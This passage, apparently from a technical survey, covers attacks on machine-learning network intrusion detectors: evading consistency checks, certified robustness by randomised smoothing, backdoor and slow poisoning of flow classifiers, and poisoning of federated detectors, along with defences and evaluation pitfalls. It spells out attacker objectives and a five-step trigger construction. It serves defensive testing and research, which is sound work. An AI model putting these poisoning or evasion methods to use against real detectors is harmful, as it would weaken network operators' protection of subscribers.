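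Consistency rules work best against an attacker who edits numbers directly. A rule could reject the impossible reply rate that FGSM produced in the linear example. But it would never reject a flood of real packets, because real packets always produce consistent numbers, however the attacker shapes the flood. These rules are therefore more useful for stored radio measurements in Open RAN, as a backup to limits on which apps can write those measurements.

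A distance check can catch strange but possible traffic. It also flags new phone models, software updates and other harmless changes. If it rejects 0.5 per cent of a million benign flows an hour, that creates 5,000 extra cases to deal with every hour. Letting flagged flows through gives attackers a way past the detector, while blocking them cuts off innocent subscribers.

Many altered samples look unusual because the attacker had no reason to make them look normal. An attacker who knows about the check can include it in the search. If R is the check's score and ρ its limit, the attacker tries to

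minimise [D(F(*p*′)) − τ]₊ + [R(F(*p*′)) − ρ]₊,

where *p*′ is an altered packet or flow that still does its damage. When the sum reaches zero, the traffic passes both the detector and the check. The check may still be worthwhile, since the attacker has to imitate normal traffic more closely and may have to weaken the attack to do it. A test that uses samples made to fool the detector alone can't measure this benefit.

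### What a certificate guarantees

When an attack fails in a test, a better attack might still succeed. A certificate proves that, for a particular input, no change within a stated region can alter the detector's output.

The most widely applicable method is randomised smoothing. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes it as adding random noise to an input and taking a majority vote over the model's answers, which works with any kind of model. For a flow with features *x*, the steps are:

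1. **Vote.** Add random noise to *x* many times, run the original detector *f* on each noisy copy, and take the most common answer. This procedure is a new, "smoothed" detector *g*.
2. **Estimate.** Run *f* on a larger set of noisy copies and calculate *p*, a cautious lower limit on the probability of that answer.
3. **Certify.** If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and *p* is above one half, the answer of *g* can't change within a radius *r* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

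The proof works because a small change to *x* shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new distributions mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much.

If σ is 0.25 and *p* is 0.90, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if the detector gives the same answer for all of 200 copies, a defender can claim with 99.9 per cent confidence only that *p* is at least 0.966, which gives a radius of 0.46. Raising that bound on *p* requires more copies, and the detector must run on every copy before it can answer.

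The certificate guarantees that the detector's answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong, so a flood that the smoothed detector misclassifies as benign can still receive a certificate. Studies therefore report certified accuracy, the share of samples that the smoothed detector both classifies correctly and certifies to a given radius. A larger σ can increase the radius, but the noise blurs the small differences that separate some attacks from normal traffic.

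### When the certified region doesn't match the traffic

A radius limits the total distance across all features, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the linear example, a radius of 0.46 covers a drop in the packet rate from 300 to 254 a second if nothing else changes. Splitting the flood among three senders keeps its full volume but moves each sender's features by a distance of 2.4, so the certificate doesn't cover it.

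*BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) addresses part of this mismatch. Ordinary smoothing gives every feature the same radius, although features such as packet size and the gap between packets follow very different distributions. BARS learns a separate amount of noise for each feature. One search adjusts each feature's share of the noise, and another adjusts the overall scale, so that the noisy copies extend towards the boundary between classes. This gives each feature its own radius *rᵢ*.

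Wang and colleagues tested BARS on Kitsune, an anomaly detector; ACID, a supervised classifier; and CADE, which looks for types of traffic absent from training. BARS certified larger regions than the baseline methods on all three. Its delays were on average 99 per cent shorter than those of methods that calculate the exact region. Wang and colleagues also used the certified regions to spot evasion, since an input with a very small region lies close to the boundary.

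BARS summarises each region by its average radius across all features, which can hide a weak point. Radii of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.01 average 0.67, but an attacker needs to exploit only the feature with radius 0.01. A tester should look at the radii of the features that an attacker can change most easily. Another limitation is that BARS certifies changes to features, and one dummy packet can change several at once.

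*CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bases its certificate on changes to packets. Its smoothing method makes noisy copies of a flow by imitating possible attacker changes, including padding packets, delaying them and inserting dummy ones. The certified region is defined by combinations of these changes. CertTA gave stronger guarantees than earlier methods in tests on six traffic-analysis models and two datasets, against three kinds of attack.

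This is closer to what a defender needs, although the tests concern general traffic analysis, not 5G signalling. The guarantee still covers only the changes included in the smoothing method, which are padding, delays and dummy packets. It doesn't cover splitting an attack among several senders, so even a very large certified region might not stop the attacker in the example. A defender would have to combine the certificate with a feature that counts traffic across senders.

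*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares certificates with actual attacks on detectors based on language models. The researchers used an XGBoost substitute model to make altered samples at perturbation sizes of 0.05 and 0.15, then took a vote over 20 noisy copies of each. The share of samples that survived the attack was higher than the certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 percentage points on one dataset.

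They treat this as a consistency check and note that the survival figure excludes samples the detector misclassified before the attack, while certified accuracy counts them as failures. They attribute the large gap between the two figures to a conservative bound based on only 200 noisy copies. A weak attack would also produce such a gap, and this attack was fixed in advance and aimed at a different model. An attacker who knew about the smoothing would average the detector's responses over many noisy copies and look for changes that change the vote.

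### How to test a defence

A tester should assume that the attacker knows the defence, including any extra checks and how the system combines several outputs. Real attackers often know less, but a defence that depends on secrecy can fail as soon as a supplier publishes a manual or an attacker buys the same product.

1. **Keep a comparison.** Train the detector with and without the defence on the same data, and test both on traffic from later sessions.
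2. **Adapt the attack.** Against adversarial training, use PGD with many steps and several random starting points, plus an attack that uses no gradients. Against an ensemble or a rejection check, search for traffic that passes every part at once. Against smoothing, average over the noise. For trees, use an exact solver.
3. **Vary the budget.** Start with no changes and increase the limit until the defence fails. Include sizes below and above those used in training, and express the limit in the attacker's terms where possible, such as seconds of delay or extra packets. If the attack gets weaker as the limit grows, or never succeeds even with an enormous limit, the attack probably has a fault.
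4. **Leave out a method.** Keep at least one way of altering traffic out of the training data, such as splitting flows or inserting packets, and use it only in the test.
5. **Replay the traffic.** Rebuild the successful cases as packets, and count only those that still do their damage.
6. **Measure the costs in the same runs.** Report attacks caught, false alarms an hour and the slowest responses under a full load, separately for each slice and kind of attack.

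The threshold needs particular care because a defence can seem to work just by making the detector flag more traffic of every kind. The table shows invented results for a detector on a network with a million benign flows an hour.

| Measure | Original | Hardened, same threshold | Hardened, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered floods missed, per 100 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Missed with up to 10% dummy packets | 40 | 8 | 25 |
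| Missed with up to 50% dummy packets | 85 | 45 | 70 |
| False alerts an hour | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Slowest 1% of decisions take at least | 3 ms | 3 ms | 3 ms |

Against attackers who use up to 10 per cent dummy packets, the defence appears to cut the number of missed altered floods from 40 to 8 at the same threshold, but it quadruples the false alerts. If the operator can handle only 1,000 alerts an hour, a fair comparison sets the hardened detector at the higher threshold, where it misses 25 altered floods and twice as many unaltered ones as the original. It then misses fewer floods overall than the original only if the attackers alter more than about 12 per cent of their floods.

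## Poisoning a detector trained in one place

The defences against evasion all take the training data as given. An attacker who can corrupt those data may not need to disguise an attack carefully, because the finished detector will already treat it as normal. In the simplest case, one operator or supplier collects all the data and trains the detector itself. (Federated training, in which corrupted updates can arrive from other parties, comes next.)

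### How corrupted data get into the training set

An attacker rarely has to break into the training database to poison a detector. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) points out that attackers usually can't reach existing training data but may be able to supply new data, for example through the public repositories and decoy machines from which defenders collect malware. An operator could draw training data from five sources, each with its own weakness.

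| Source | How it enters training | How an attacker could corrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Captured traffic | A probe or network function records flows or signalling | Send traffic past the capture point |
| Automatic labels | Signature rules, or the current detector, mark each record benign or malicious | Send attacks that the labelling tool misses |
| Analysts' labels | Staff confirm or dismiss alerts | Make attacks look like harmless faults, or take over an analyst's account |
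| Purchased or public datasets | A supplier provides records and labels together | Tamper with the supplier's copy, or contribute to a public one |
| Replayed old samples | The training software stores some past samples and mixes them into later updates | Gain write access to the store |

Automatic labelling turns evasion into poisoning. If a flood evades the current detector, the labelling software marks it as benign, and the next version of the detector learns to classify similar floods as benign.

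### An optimisation inside an optimisation

To choose poison well, an attacker has to predict how the defender's training will respond to it. Write *D* for the clean training data, *P* for the poison and θ\*(*P*) for the parameters that training produces from both. The attacker tries to

maximise *A*(θ\*(*P*)) over the allowed choices of *P*,

where θ\*(*P*) is the θ that minimises *L*(θ, *D* ∪ *P*).

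In the first line, the attacker chooses the poison *P*, and *A* measures the attacker's success, such as the share of a planned flood that the trained detector lets through. The second line is the defender's ordinary training, with loss *L*. The detector's parameters are fixed in an evasion attack, but here they change with each candidate for *P*, so an exact search would have to retrain the detector every time. Attackers can save effort by using a smaller substitute model or a rule of thumb.

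In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels but not the features. For example, if enough floods are labelled "benign", a supervised classifier will miss floods. Ordinary tests often reveal the damage.

Anomaly detectors that train on unlabelled traffic have no labels to flip, but an attacker can gradually shift what they classify as normal, as in the earlier PFCP example.

A backdoor needs a trigger, such as a pause of 0.3 seconds after the third packet. The attacker can add this pause to malicious flows and falsely label them benign. Alternatively, the attacker can add it to benign flows and leave their labels correct, so checking the labels reveals nothing wrong. Either way, the detector learns to associate the pause with benign traffic, and the attacker later adds the pause to a real attack to evade detection. Correct-label backdoors usually need more poisoned samples, but the attacker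 doesn't have to control the labelling.

### Slowly changing what counts as normal

Work on slow poisoning of traffic detectors began with internet backbone networks. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) used measurements from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 sites. The detector read the traffic volume on 54 links every five minutes and kept the top four principal components of a week's traffic.

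The attacker controlled one site and planned a denial-of-service flood along one route. In the week before the flood, the attacker sent varying amounts of junk traffic along that route. Principal component analysis treats the directions in which traffic varies most as normal, so those directions turned towards the route and the flood no longer stood out.

Without poisoning, the detector missed 4 per cent of floods. Adding an average of 4 per cent to the traffic on the route's links doubled that share, and adding 10 per cent raised it to 24 per cent. In these tests, the attacker sent more junk when the site's own traffic was high, which worked better than randomly sending either nothing or a fixed amount. In a slower "boiling frog" version, the attacker increased the volume by 5 per cent each week, and after three weeks the flood had a 50 per cent chance of going undetected. Keeping more than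 four directions didn't help the detector. In *Antidote* (2009), the same team developed a defence for this kind of detector.

The share of the training data that an attacker controls matters as much as how long they keep poisoning it. The toy PFCP detector retrains monthly and starts with a limit of 40 requests a second. If an attacker sends bursts exactly at the limit during one second in ten, the standard deviation grows and the limit rises to 53, then 67, 84 and 105. After ten months, a flood of 400 requests a second passes undetected. If the attacker can fill only one second in twenty, the limit levels off at about 72, because normal traffic then outweighs the bursts.

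Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analyse such limits for a detector that measures distance from the centre of its training data. They derive the best possible attack and bounds on its effect, both for an attacker who controls all the traffic and for one who controls a fixed share. They also suggest limiting the false alarms the attacker may cause, since too many would reveal the poisoning. In a mobile network, one phone supplies a tiny share of the data for a baseline covering a whole cell, but all the data for a baseline covering only that phone. Per-device baselines are therefore easier to poison, though they may catch smaller changes in behaviour.

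Later work studies the poisoning of other detectors. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a Purdue University dissertation, estimates how many poisoned samples an attacker would need against three common methods, including LOF, which *SAGE-5GC* also tested. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) examines autoencoders that keep training on new data. To stop a slow shift, Abstractions Lab's *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference* recommends freezing updates when the data drift abnormally. However, attackers can also target a drift detector, a problem Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) investigate for malware classifiers.

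### Backdoors with correct labels

*Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) appears to be the first full account of backdoor attacks on network flow classifiers that leave training labels correct. The attacker can add connections to future training traffic but can't remove any, change labels or tamper with the training software. The detector uses totals and connection counts for each machine and destination port over 30 seconds.

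The attacker builds the trigger in five steps:

1. **Choose features.** Train a decision tree on a small sample of labelled traffic and pick the eight features that best separate malicious from benign.
2. **Choose values.** For each feature, take a value near the top of its range in malicious traffic. High values suit an attacker who can only add connections.
3. **Find a real example.** Pick the malicious record closest to those values.
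4. **Extract the connections.** Find an unbroken run of logged connections that produces roughly the same values.
5. **Insert them.** Make the same connections from a machine whose traffic the defender labels benign.

Malware that later makes those connections as well should look benign to the detector.

Severi and colleagues tested this on CTU-13, the non-mobile botnet dataset. Against boosted decision trees, the attack success rate reached 70 per cent with 0.1 per cent of the training records poisoned, and 95 per cent with 1 per cent poisoned. They counted only attacks that an unpoisoned model had caught. A neural network was generally harder to poison. The F1 score on ordinary traffic fell by less than 0.037 on average.

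The attacker did not need to query the detector, because the decision tree guided the attack at least as well, on average, as a method that queried it. The poisoned records were also hard to find. An isolation forest trained on clean data detected them with an F1 score of at most 0.019.

The attack became harder when the detector's inputs were changed to features that an autoencoder had learned from blocks of 100 connections. With a trigger that filled half of each block, poisoning 1 per cent of the data gave a success rate of only 6.6 per cent, and poisoning 10 per cent gave 63 per cent. The detector is still vulnerable, but an attacker who can poison only a small share of the data would usually fail.

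The attack depends on how the defender assigns labels, because the inserted connections imitate malicious traffic. A labelling tool that inspects individual connections might mark them malicious and stop the backdoor from working. The attacker also had a labelled sample from the same recording as the test data, whereas a real outsider would have to find a similar sample elsewhere. Severi and colleagues acknowledge that another version of their trigger, generated by a statistical model, could contain TCP connections that can't occur in practice.

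### Ten flows in a million

Far smaller amounts of poison can work if the attacker can edit flow records directly. *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues, October 2026) reports successful backdoors with as little as 0.001 per cent of the training data poisoned. The experiments used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the laboratory recording of ordinary network traffic described earlier, which contains no 5G traffic.

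The paper doesn't give the size of its training set, so the percentage can't be converted into an exact count. It would be 10 flows in a training set of one million, or 100 in a set of ten million, too few for a reviewer to find by reading through the records.

The team trained a neural network with five hidden layers and poisoned one feature at a time, at rates from 0.0005 to 1 per cent. Timing features were the most vulnerable on average across botnet, brute-force and two kinds of denial-of-service traffic. Triggers in the total time between packets in either direction, or in the longest gap in a flow, came close to the maximum success rate at very low poisoning rates. Triggers in packet rates needed much higher poisoning rates. Some of the features that an attacker can most easily change were therefore among the most effective for a backdoor.

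The headline figure doesn't hold for every attack. In the published results for brute-force traffic, the success rate was 28 per cent with 0.001 per cent of the data poisoned, 79 per cent with 0.002 per cent, and 100 per cent with 0.005 per cent, or 50 flows in a million. Poisoning two features at once sometimes worked better. Two packet-rate features that were weak triggers on their own together gave a success rate near 100 per cent, even at the lowest poisoning rates tested.

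Spelter and colleagues don't say whether the poisoned flows kept their correct labels. They changed feature values, not packets, so a consistency check might find some of the poisoned records. An attacker who could only send traffic would have to create the trigger in real packets, as Severi and colleagues tried to do. The two studies' poisoning rates therefore apply to different attackers, and the lower rate doesn't mean that a subscriber could plant a backdoor with ten flows.

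### Corrupted samples that return at every update

A neural network that trains only on new attacks tends to forget old ones. One remedy is a replay buffer, a store of past samples that the software mixes into each update. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, posted August 2026) tests what happens when an attacker can write to this buffer.

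The experiment used CICIDS2017, another dataset of ordinary network traffic, and introduced its eight classes two at a time. The final model was 0.5 per cent accurate without replay and 99.9 per cent accurate with a replay buffer that kept 10 per cent of each class's training flows.

In the first attack, the team changed every label in the buffer to a randomly chosen wrong one. Accuracy fell from 99.95 to 0.53 per cent even with the smallest buffer, which kept 1 per cent of each class, about 6,800 flows in all. The paper's 1 per cent "poison rate" is the share of flows kept in the buffer, not the share of the buffer that the attacker corrupted.

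The final accuracy almost matches the share of test flows in the last two classes (1,181 of 227,723), so the model probably still recognised the newest attacks and misclassified everything older. At that accuracy, it must have labelled more than 99 per cent of benign flows as attacks. An operator would notice this immediately, but the detector would be useless until someone repaired it.

In the second attack, a backdoor, the team put a trigger into the timing features of some stored samples and labelled them benign. Overall accuracy stayed between 97.8 and 99.9 per cent, depending on the buffer size. The team estimated the attack success rate for each combination of three buffer sizes and three updates. Six of the nine estimates were between 95 and 100 per cent, but the other three were 150, 199 and 220 per cent, which is impossible because the rate is a share of flows.

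Ariffin and colleagues explain the impossible figures. They had subtracted a clean model's errors from the poisoned model's and divided the difference by the number of newly triggered flows. In one case there were only 20 such flows, so ordinary differences between the two models distorted the result. In the others, triggers from an earlier round were still in the test set. The backdoor clearly worked, but its exact success rate is uncertain. A direct test would add the trigger to new attacks that the clean model catches and count how many the poisoned model misses.

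The experiment also gave the attacker more access than the paper's warning about a "single corruption" suggests, because the team corrupted the buffer again after every update. Benign traffic appeared only in the first batch of data, so no new benign flows could correct the false labels later. Label flipping might do less damage in a live network, where benign traffic arrives all the time.

### Why ordinary test accuracy misses a backdoor

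A backdoored detector behaves normally unless its input contains the trigger, and ordinary test data contain few triggers or none. If a tester sets aside a million flows from a pool in which 0.001 per cent are poisoned, about ten will carry the trigger. Misclassifying all ten would lower accuracy by only 0.001 percentage points. If the attacker gave those flows false labels, the test would count the detector's wrong answers as correct, and accuracy would not fall at all.

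Scores that weight every class equally, such as macro F1, are more sensitive. In the replay experiment, macro F1 fell from 0.996 to 0.968 with the smallest buffer and to 0.893 with the largest. But one of the eight classes had only two test flows, and missing one of them would lower macro F1 by about 0.04. A fall of this size is therefore a reason to investigate but does not prove poisoning.

### Tracing data and auditing labels

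An operator can record where each sample came from, when it arrived and who or what labelled it, and keep a cryptographic fingerprint of the stored copy. The fingerprints would expose changes to a replay buffer, unless the attacker could rewrite the fingerprints too. Ariffin and colleagues recommend protecting and auditing the buffer but didn't test either measure.

Tracing needs no clean data, but it can't detect poison that arrives as real captured traffic, as the backdoor in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* does. Tracing is most useful once the operator knows that a source was compromised, because it shows which samples to remove.

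Label audits look for samples whose labels don't fit their features. The best measurements come from image data. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studied an attack that changes 3 per cent of the labels in a set of 50,000 small images but not the images themselves. The resulting backdoor worked on 99.7 per cent of images containing the trigger.

One audit looks for mislabelled pictures by comparing each picture's label with those of its nearest neighbours. Its success depended mainly on which model's features it used to measure nearness. ROC-AUC was 0.546, barely better than guessing, with features from the poisoned model, and 0.967 with features from a public model that was not trained on the labels. The poisoned model had learned to place mislabelled pictures near others with the same false label, so their labels tended to match their neighbours'.

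Deleting suspicious samples also removes good data. In one test, the established defence SPECTRE stopped the attack but deleted 20 per cent of every class. An audit that used the public model's features deleted 6 per cent and resulted in higher accuracy and a lower attack success rate. On three harder pairs of classes, the attack retained about a quarter of its success after that audit. Beyond a certain point, finding more of the false labels no longer weakened the backdoor. An attacker who knew how the audit worked could also evade it.

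An operator could try the same approach with raw flow features, or with an encoder trained on unlabelled traffic. Dey and Islam tested neither, and distances between flows may be less informative than distances between images. A label audit also can't be expected to find backdoors planted in correctly labelled samples. Their advice to retrain the model and measure the attack again still applies to traffic, because the audit with the best detection score didn't always produce the safest model.

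### Searching for the trigger

An operator with only the finished detector and a little trusted data can search for the trigger. Spelter and colleagues take malicious flows and change one feature at a time, by adding an amount to it or by replacing it with either a fixed value or values from benign flows. For each feature, they record the smallest change that makes most of the flows (for example, 80 per cent) pass as benign, and the highest success rate that any change achieves.

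On its own, this search also finds features that were not poisoned, because even clean detectors are sensitive to some features. When the team poisoned the rate of packets sent back by the server, 20 other features needed smaller changes than that rate did to fool the detector.

They therefore trained a second model of the same design through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, using a small set of trusted data. They ran the search on both models and compared the results. For each feature, *d* is the difference in the smallest change needed and *a* is the difference in the highest success rate, each divided by its largest value across all features. The suspicion score is

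(*d* + *a* + √(*d*² + *a*²)) / 3.

When the trigger was in the flow's duration, *d* was 1 and *a* was 0.88, for a score of 1.07. The next feature scored 0.67, so the trigger stood out. When the trigger was in the total time between returning packets, that feature came second with 0.89, behind an unpoisoned feature with 0.91. This result doesn't support the paper's claim that the poisoned feature stands out in every case, so an analyst should examine the first few features, not just the top one. The published rankings cover only triggers in single features, although some of the strongest backdoors used two.

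The method relies on the trusted data being clean. With 10 poisoned flows in a million, a random sample of 10,000 flows has about a 10 per cent chance of containing any of them. At the 0.1 per cent rate in the 2023 study, a sample that size would contain about ten, so the operator would need data from a source the attacker couldn't reach rather than a random sample.

### Removing samples or pruning neurons

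Once the operator knows the likely trigger, the most direct remedy is to delete or correct the training samples that contain it and train a new detector. Spelter and colleagues propose this but give no results for it. The remedy requires the original training data, and a common trigger value could also match many harmless flows. Severi and colleagues warn that data cleaning can remove many benign samples.

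Pruning modifies the detector itself. The team compared how each neuron responded to flows with and without the suspected trigger, then switched off the neurons most closely tied to the trigger, one at a time, until the backdoor's success rate was low enough. They then briefly trained the remaining network on clean flows it hadn't seen. The table shows the results for brute-force traffic.

| Training data poisoned | Attack success before pruning | After pruning and retraining |
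|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.010% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.050% | 100% | 1% |

Pruning nearly removed the backdoor in four of the five cases, and the team reports that accuracy on ordinary traffic held up. In the fifth, about a quarter of the triggered attacks still passed. That case used the smallest amount of poison that gave a 100 per cent success rate before pruning, but the paper doesn't explain why pruning worked less well there than at higher poisoning rates. Repeated training runs would show whether it was chance.

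An operator can confirm that pruning worked only by measuring the success rate again with the correct trigger. If the search identified the wrong feature, pruning could remove harmless neurons while the measured success rate was near zero. A tester can check the procedure by planting a known trigger in a copy of the training data, training a detector on it, and asking a colleague who doesn't know the trigger to find and remove it. The tester can then measure how many triggered attacks still pass, how many more false alarms the repaired detector raises, and how much trusted data the work required.

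## Poisoning a detector trained by many parties

In federated learning, the server that combines the participants' models never receives the traffic they were trained on, so it can't trace or audit training samples as an operator training a detector on its own data can.

Participants accept this because each site can learn from attacks seen at the others. Pooling their traffic would also allow this, but Sameera K. M., Vinod P. and colleagues (2025), in *WeiDetect*, point out that privacy rules restrict pooling and that processing so much data centrally is slow and expensive. The participants could be rival operators, one operator's edge sites, or the owners of millions of phones and sensors.

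### One round of federated averaging

The standard way to combine the models is federated averaging. Write *w* for the parameters of the shared model. Each round has four steps:

1. **Send.** The server sends *w* to the participants, or clients, that it has chosen for the round.
2. **Train.** Each client *k* trains the model on its own data for a few passes and gets new parameters *wₖ*.
3. **Return.** The client sends back *wₖ*, or just the update *uₖ* = *wₖ* − *w*.
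4. **Average.** The server computes *w*′ = *w* + Σ (*nₖ*/*n*) *uₖ*, where *nₖ* is the number of samples client *k* trained on and *n* is the total. The next round starts from *w*′.

An attacker can exploit the weights *nₖ*/*n* if the server relies on each client to report its own *nₖ*. If ten clients hold 1,000 flows each and one claims to hold 9,000, that client gets half of the total weight. Sameera K. M. and colleagues give every client equal weight, which prevents this but lets an attacker gain weight by registering fake clients, known as Sybils.

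### Corrupting the data or the update

An attacker can poison a client's training data or the update that the client sends to the server. In data poisoning, the client follows the normal training procedure but uses corrupted samples. Update poisoning changes the values in the update directly, so it works even if the client's data are clean.

Data poisoning needs less access than model poisoning. A hijacked phone that sends disguised flood traffic through an edge site's capture point can corrupt that site's training data, even if the site itself has not been compromised. The site still computes its update by ordinary training, which limits how far it can move the shared model in one round.

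Update poisoning requires control of the client's software but has no such limit. Suppose the server gives *n* clients equal weight and the honest updates average *a*. An attacker who wants the overall average to be *t* sends

*nt* − (*n* − 1)*a*.

The attacker has to guess *a*, but honest updates shrink as training converges, so a guess of zero may be close enough late in training. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven, 2025) cites earlier work in which a single client planted a backdoor in one round by altering its update.

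### What the median protects, and what it ignores

Suppose ten edge sites train a flood detector by averaging their updates, and each update is a single number, the change in the weight that the detector gives to the request rate. Nine honest sites send 1.0, which would make the detector more sensitive to floods. The tenth is malicious and sends −10. The average is (9 × 1.0 − 10) / 10 = −0.1, so the detector becomes slightly less sensitive. Using the median, or middle value, instead of the average would give an update of 1.0.

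If an honest site takes the malicious site's place and sends 3.0 because only it has seen a new kind of flood, the average rises to 1.2 and the other sites learn a little from its experience. The median stays at 1.0 until half of the sites have seen the new flood. A rule that protects the detector from one bad site can therefore also stop the sites from learning about attacks that only a few of them have seen, which was their reason for training together.

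The median is one form of robust aggregation. Sheikhi and colleagues describe several others:

- **Trimmed mean** drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest.
- **Krum** compares whole updates. If the server expects at most *f* malicious clients among *n*, Krum keeps the one update that lies closest to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours and discards the others.
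- **Bulyan** first selects a group of updates in a similar way to Krum, then takes their trimmed mean.
- **FLTrust** gives each client a trust score with the help of a small clean dataset on the server, and weights the updates by these scores.
- **FoolsGold** reduces the influence of clients whose updates look too much alike, since Sybils usually share a goal.

| Rule | Nine sites at 1.0, malicious site at −10 | Nine sites at 1.0, honest site at 3.0 |
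|---|---|---|
| Average | −0.1 | 1.2 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Krum, with *f* = 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A trust score could in principle distinguish the malicious update from the honest one, because the malicious update would make the model worse on clean data and the honest one might not. But the server can reward the honest site for discovering the new flood only if the server's own data already contain that flood.

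An attacker can also send updates close to the honest ones. Suppose nine honest sites send 0.6, 0.7 and so on up to 1.4, with a median of 1.0. A tenth site that sends 0.6 lowers the median to 0.95, as much as if it had sent −10, but its update looks like an honest one. The honest sites would partly correct this in later rounds, but several attackers could shift the median further. Sheikhi and colleagues cite work by Fang and colleagues (2020) in which attackers got past Krum and the trimmed mean by crafting updates that agreed with one another, and still damaged the model.

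### Attacks on federated detectors

Nguyen and colleagues (2020) showed that backdoors work on federated detectors for connected devices, according to Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues in *Federated Learning Under Attack*. Hijacked devices added small amounts of malicious traffic to the training data, and the shared detector learned to let it through. Sameera K. M. and colleagues report that the tests used data from 46 devices and that the backdoor got past advanced defences. They also describe a later attack, PT-GAN, which generates slightly altered samples with correct labels and reduced a federated detector's performance by 28 per cent.

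Nowroozi and colleagues compare label flipping with two other kinds of data poisoning in experiments reported in a preprint, *Federated Learning Under Attack* (2024), and a journal version published in 2025. Feature poisoning keeps the labels but changes the values of the most influential feature. VagueGAN, which appears only in the journal version, uses a generative network to produce poisoned samples. One of two clients is malicious in the preprint, and one of ten in the journal version. Both versions use federated averaging on two general traffic datasets, labelled CIC and UNSW in the papers.

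The papers conclude that label flipping fails because it damages the detector so obviously, and that feature poisoning is more dangerous because accuracy stays high. The label-flipping results are hard to interpret:

| Share of the malicious client's data with flipped labels | Accuracy, CIC | Accuracy, UNSW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.80% | 80.27% |
| 1% | 4.28% | 85.54% |
| 2% | 5.37% | 9.51% |
| 3% | 96.80% | 10.00% |
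| 4% | 94.86% | 80.72% |
| 5% | 77.39% | 28.15% |
| 7% | 12.56% | 82.53% |
| 10% | 3.20% | 88.16% |
| 15% | 4.47% | 67.93% |
| 20% | 12.81% | 17.95% |
| 25% | 92.04% | 70.97% |

Adding more poison should not repeatedly destroy and restore a detector's performance. On CIC, the highest and lowest scores, 96.80 and 3.20 per cent, add up to exactly 100. A detector that gave every flow the same label would get one of these scores if 96.8 per cent of the test flows belonged to one class. The clients' average training loss on clean CIC data was 0.64, only slightly below the 0.69 of a model that gives both classes equal probability. The detectors had probably learned very little, with or without poison, so small changes between runs could flip most of their predictions.

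The high "attack success rate" for feature poisoning is also doubtful. To measure it, Nowroozi and colleagues gave each test flow the average feature value of the opposite class. The reported rate is close to accuracy in every case, whether both are near 96 per cent or both near 5. This would happen if the rate were accuracy on the altered flows, in which case a high value would mean that the attack had failed. The defence proposed in the journal version, which trains on randomly chosen features, reduced this rate to between 1 and 34 per cent, so its benefit is doubtful for the same reason.

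The two versions also report server results for label flipping and feature poisoning that are identical to four decimal places wherever both give a figure. A malicious client with a tenth of the weight would not produce the same results as one with half, so the journal version can't show what one malicious client in ten would do. VagueGAN reduced accuracy to between 12 and 31 per cent across the two datasets, but it relies on the same kind of model.

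The undefended runs in *WeiDetect* provide better evidence. When three malicious clients out of 20 each altered 10 per cent of their samples from one class, recall for that class fell from 76.1 to 3.6 per cent under plain averaging, but the overall F1 score fell only from 89.8 to 76.0. On a second dataset, a similar attack lowered overall F1 by less than three points, so a tester who looks only at the overall score could miss a targeted attack.

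### A reputation for each client

Krum, the median and the trimmed mean use only the current round's updates. Sheikhi and colleagues designed Hybrid Reputation Aggregation (HRA) for 5G and edge networks so that the server also takes into account each client's behaviour in earlier rounds.

In each round, the server finds the geometric median of the updated models, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. It then measures each client's distance Δ from that point. A client within 3.0 gets a score φ of 1, a client beyond 7.0 gets 0, and the score falls in a straight line between the two, so a distance of 5.0 gives 0.5. The client's reputation *r* changes more slowly:

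new *r* = ρ*r* + (1 − ρ)φ,

where ρ sets how long the server's memory lasts. The client's weight in the average is *r* × φ. With ρ at 0.9, a client with a reputation of 1 that strays beyond 7.0 loses all its weight in that round, but its reputation falls only to 0.9. After ten bad rounds in a row, it has fallen to 0.35.

The team tested HRA with ten clients, seven of them malicious, and trained a logistic regression to separate attack traffic from benign traffic. The malicious clients' attacks included flipped labels, random noise, backdoors and reversed updates. One dataset came from the team's own 5G testbed, which had an open-source core and several slices. The other was a version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a general-traffic dataset.

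| Rule | Accuracy, 5G testbed | Accuracy, general traffic | Recall, general traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 98.66% | 96.60% | 91.8% |
| Bulyan | 96.15% | 88.73% | 29.0% |
| FLTrust | 74.02% | 80.71% | not given |
| Median | 71.24% | 57.15% | 55.9% |
| Geometric median | 53.31% | 86.75% | 0.9% |
| Average | 47.31% | 65.11% | 3.5% |
| Krum | 23.73% | 49.10% | 99.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 22.85% | 52.06% | 33.9% |

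With the geometric median, the detector was 86.75 per cent accurate on general traffic but detected fewer than one attack in a hundred. HRA did far better than every other rule on general traffic, but led Bulyan by only 2.5 points on the 5G data. The accuracy figures are averages over five runs. The recall figures seem to come from single runs, since some pairs of accuracy and recall figures are inconsistent with each other.

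Both halves of the design contributed to accuracy on the 5G data, which fell to 84.77 per cent without the reputations and was 78.52 per cent with the reputations alone.

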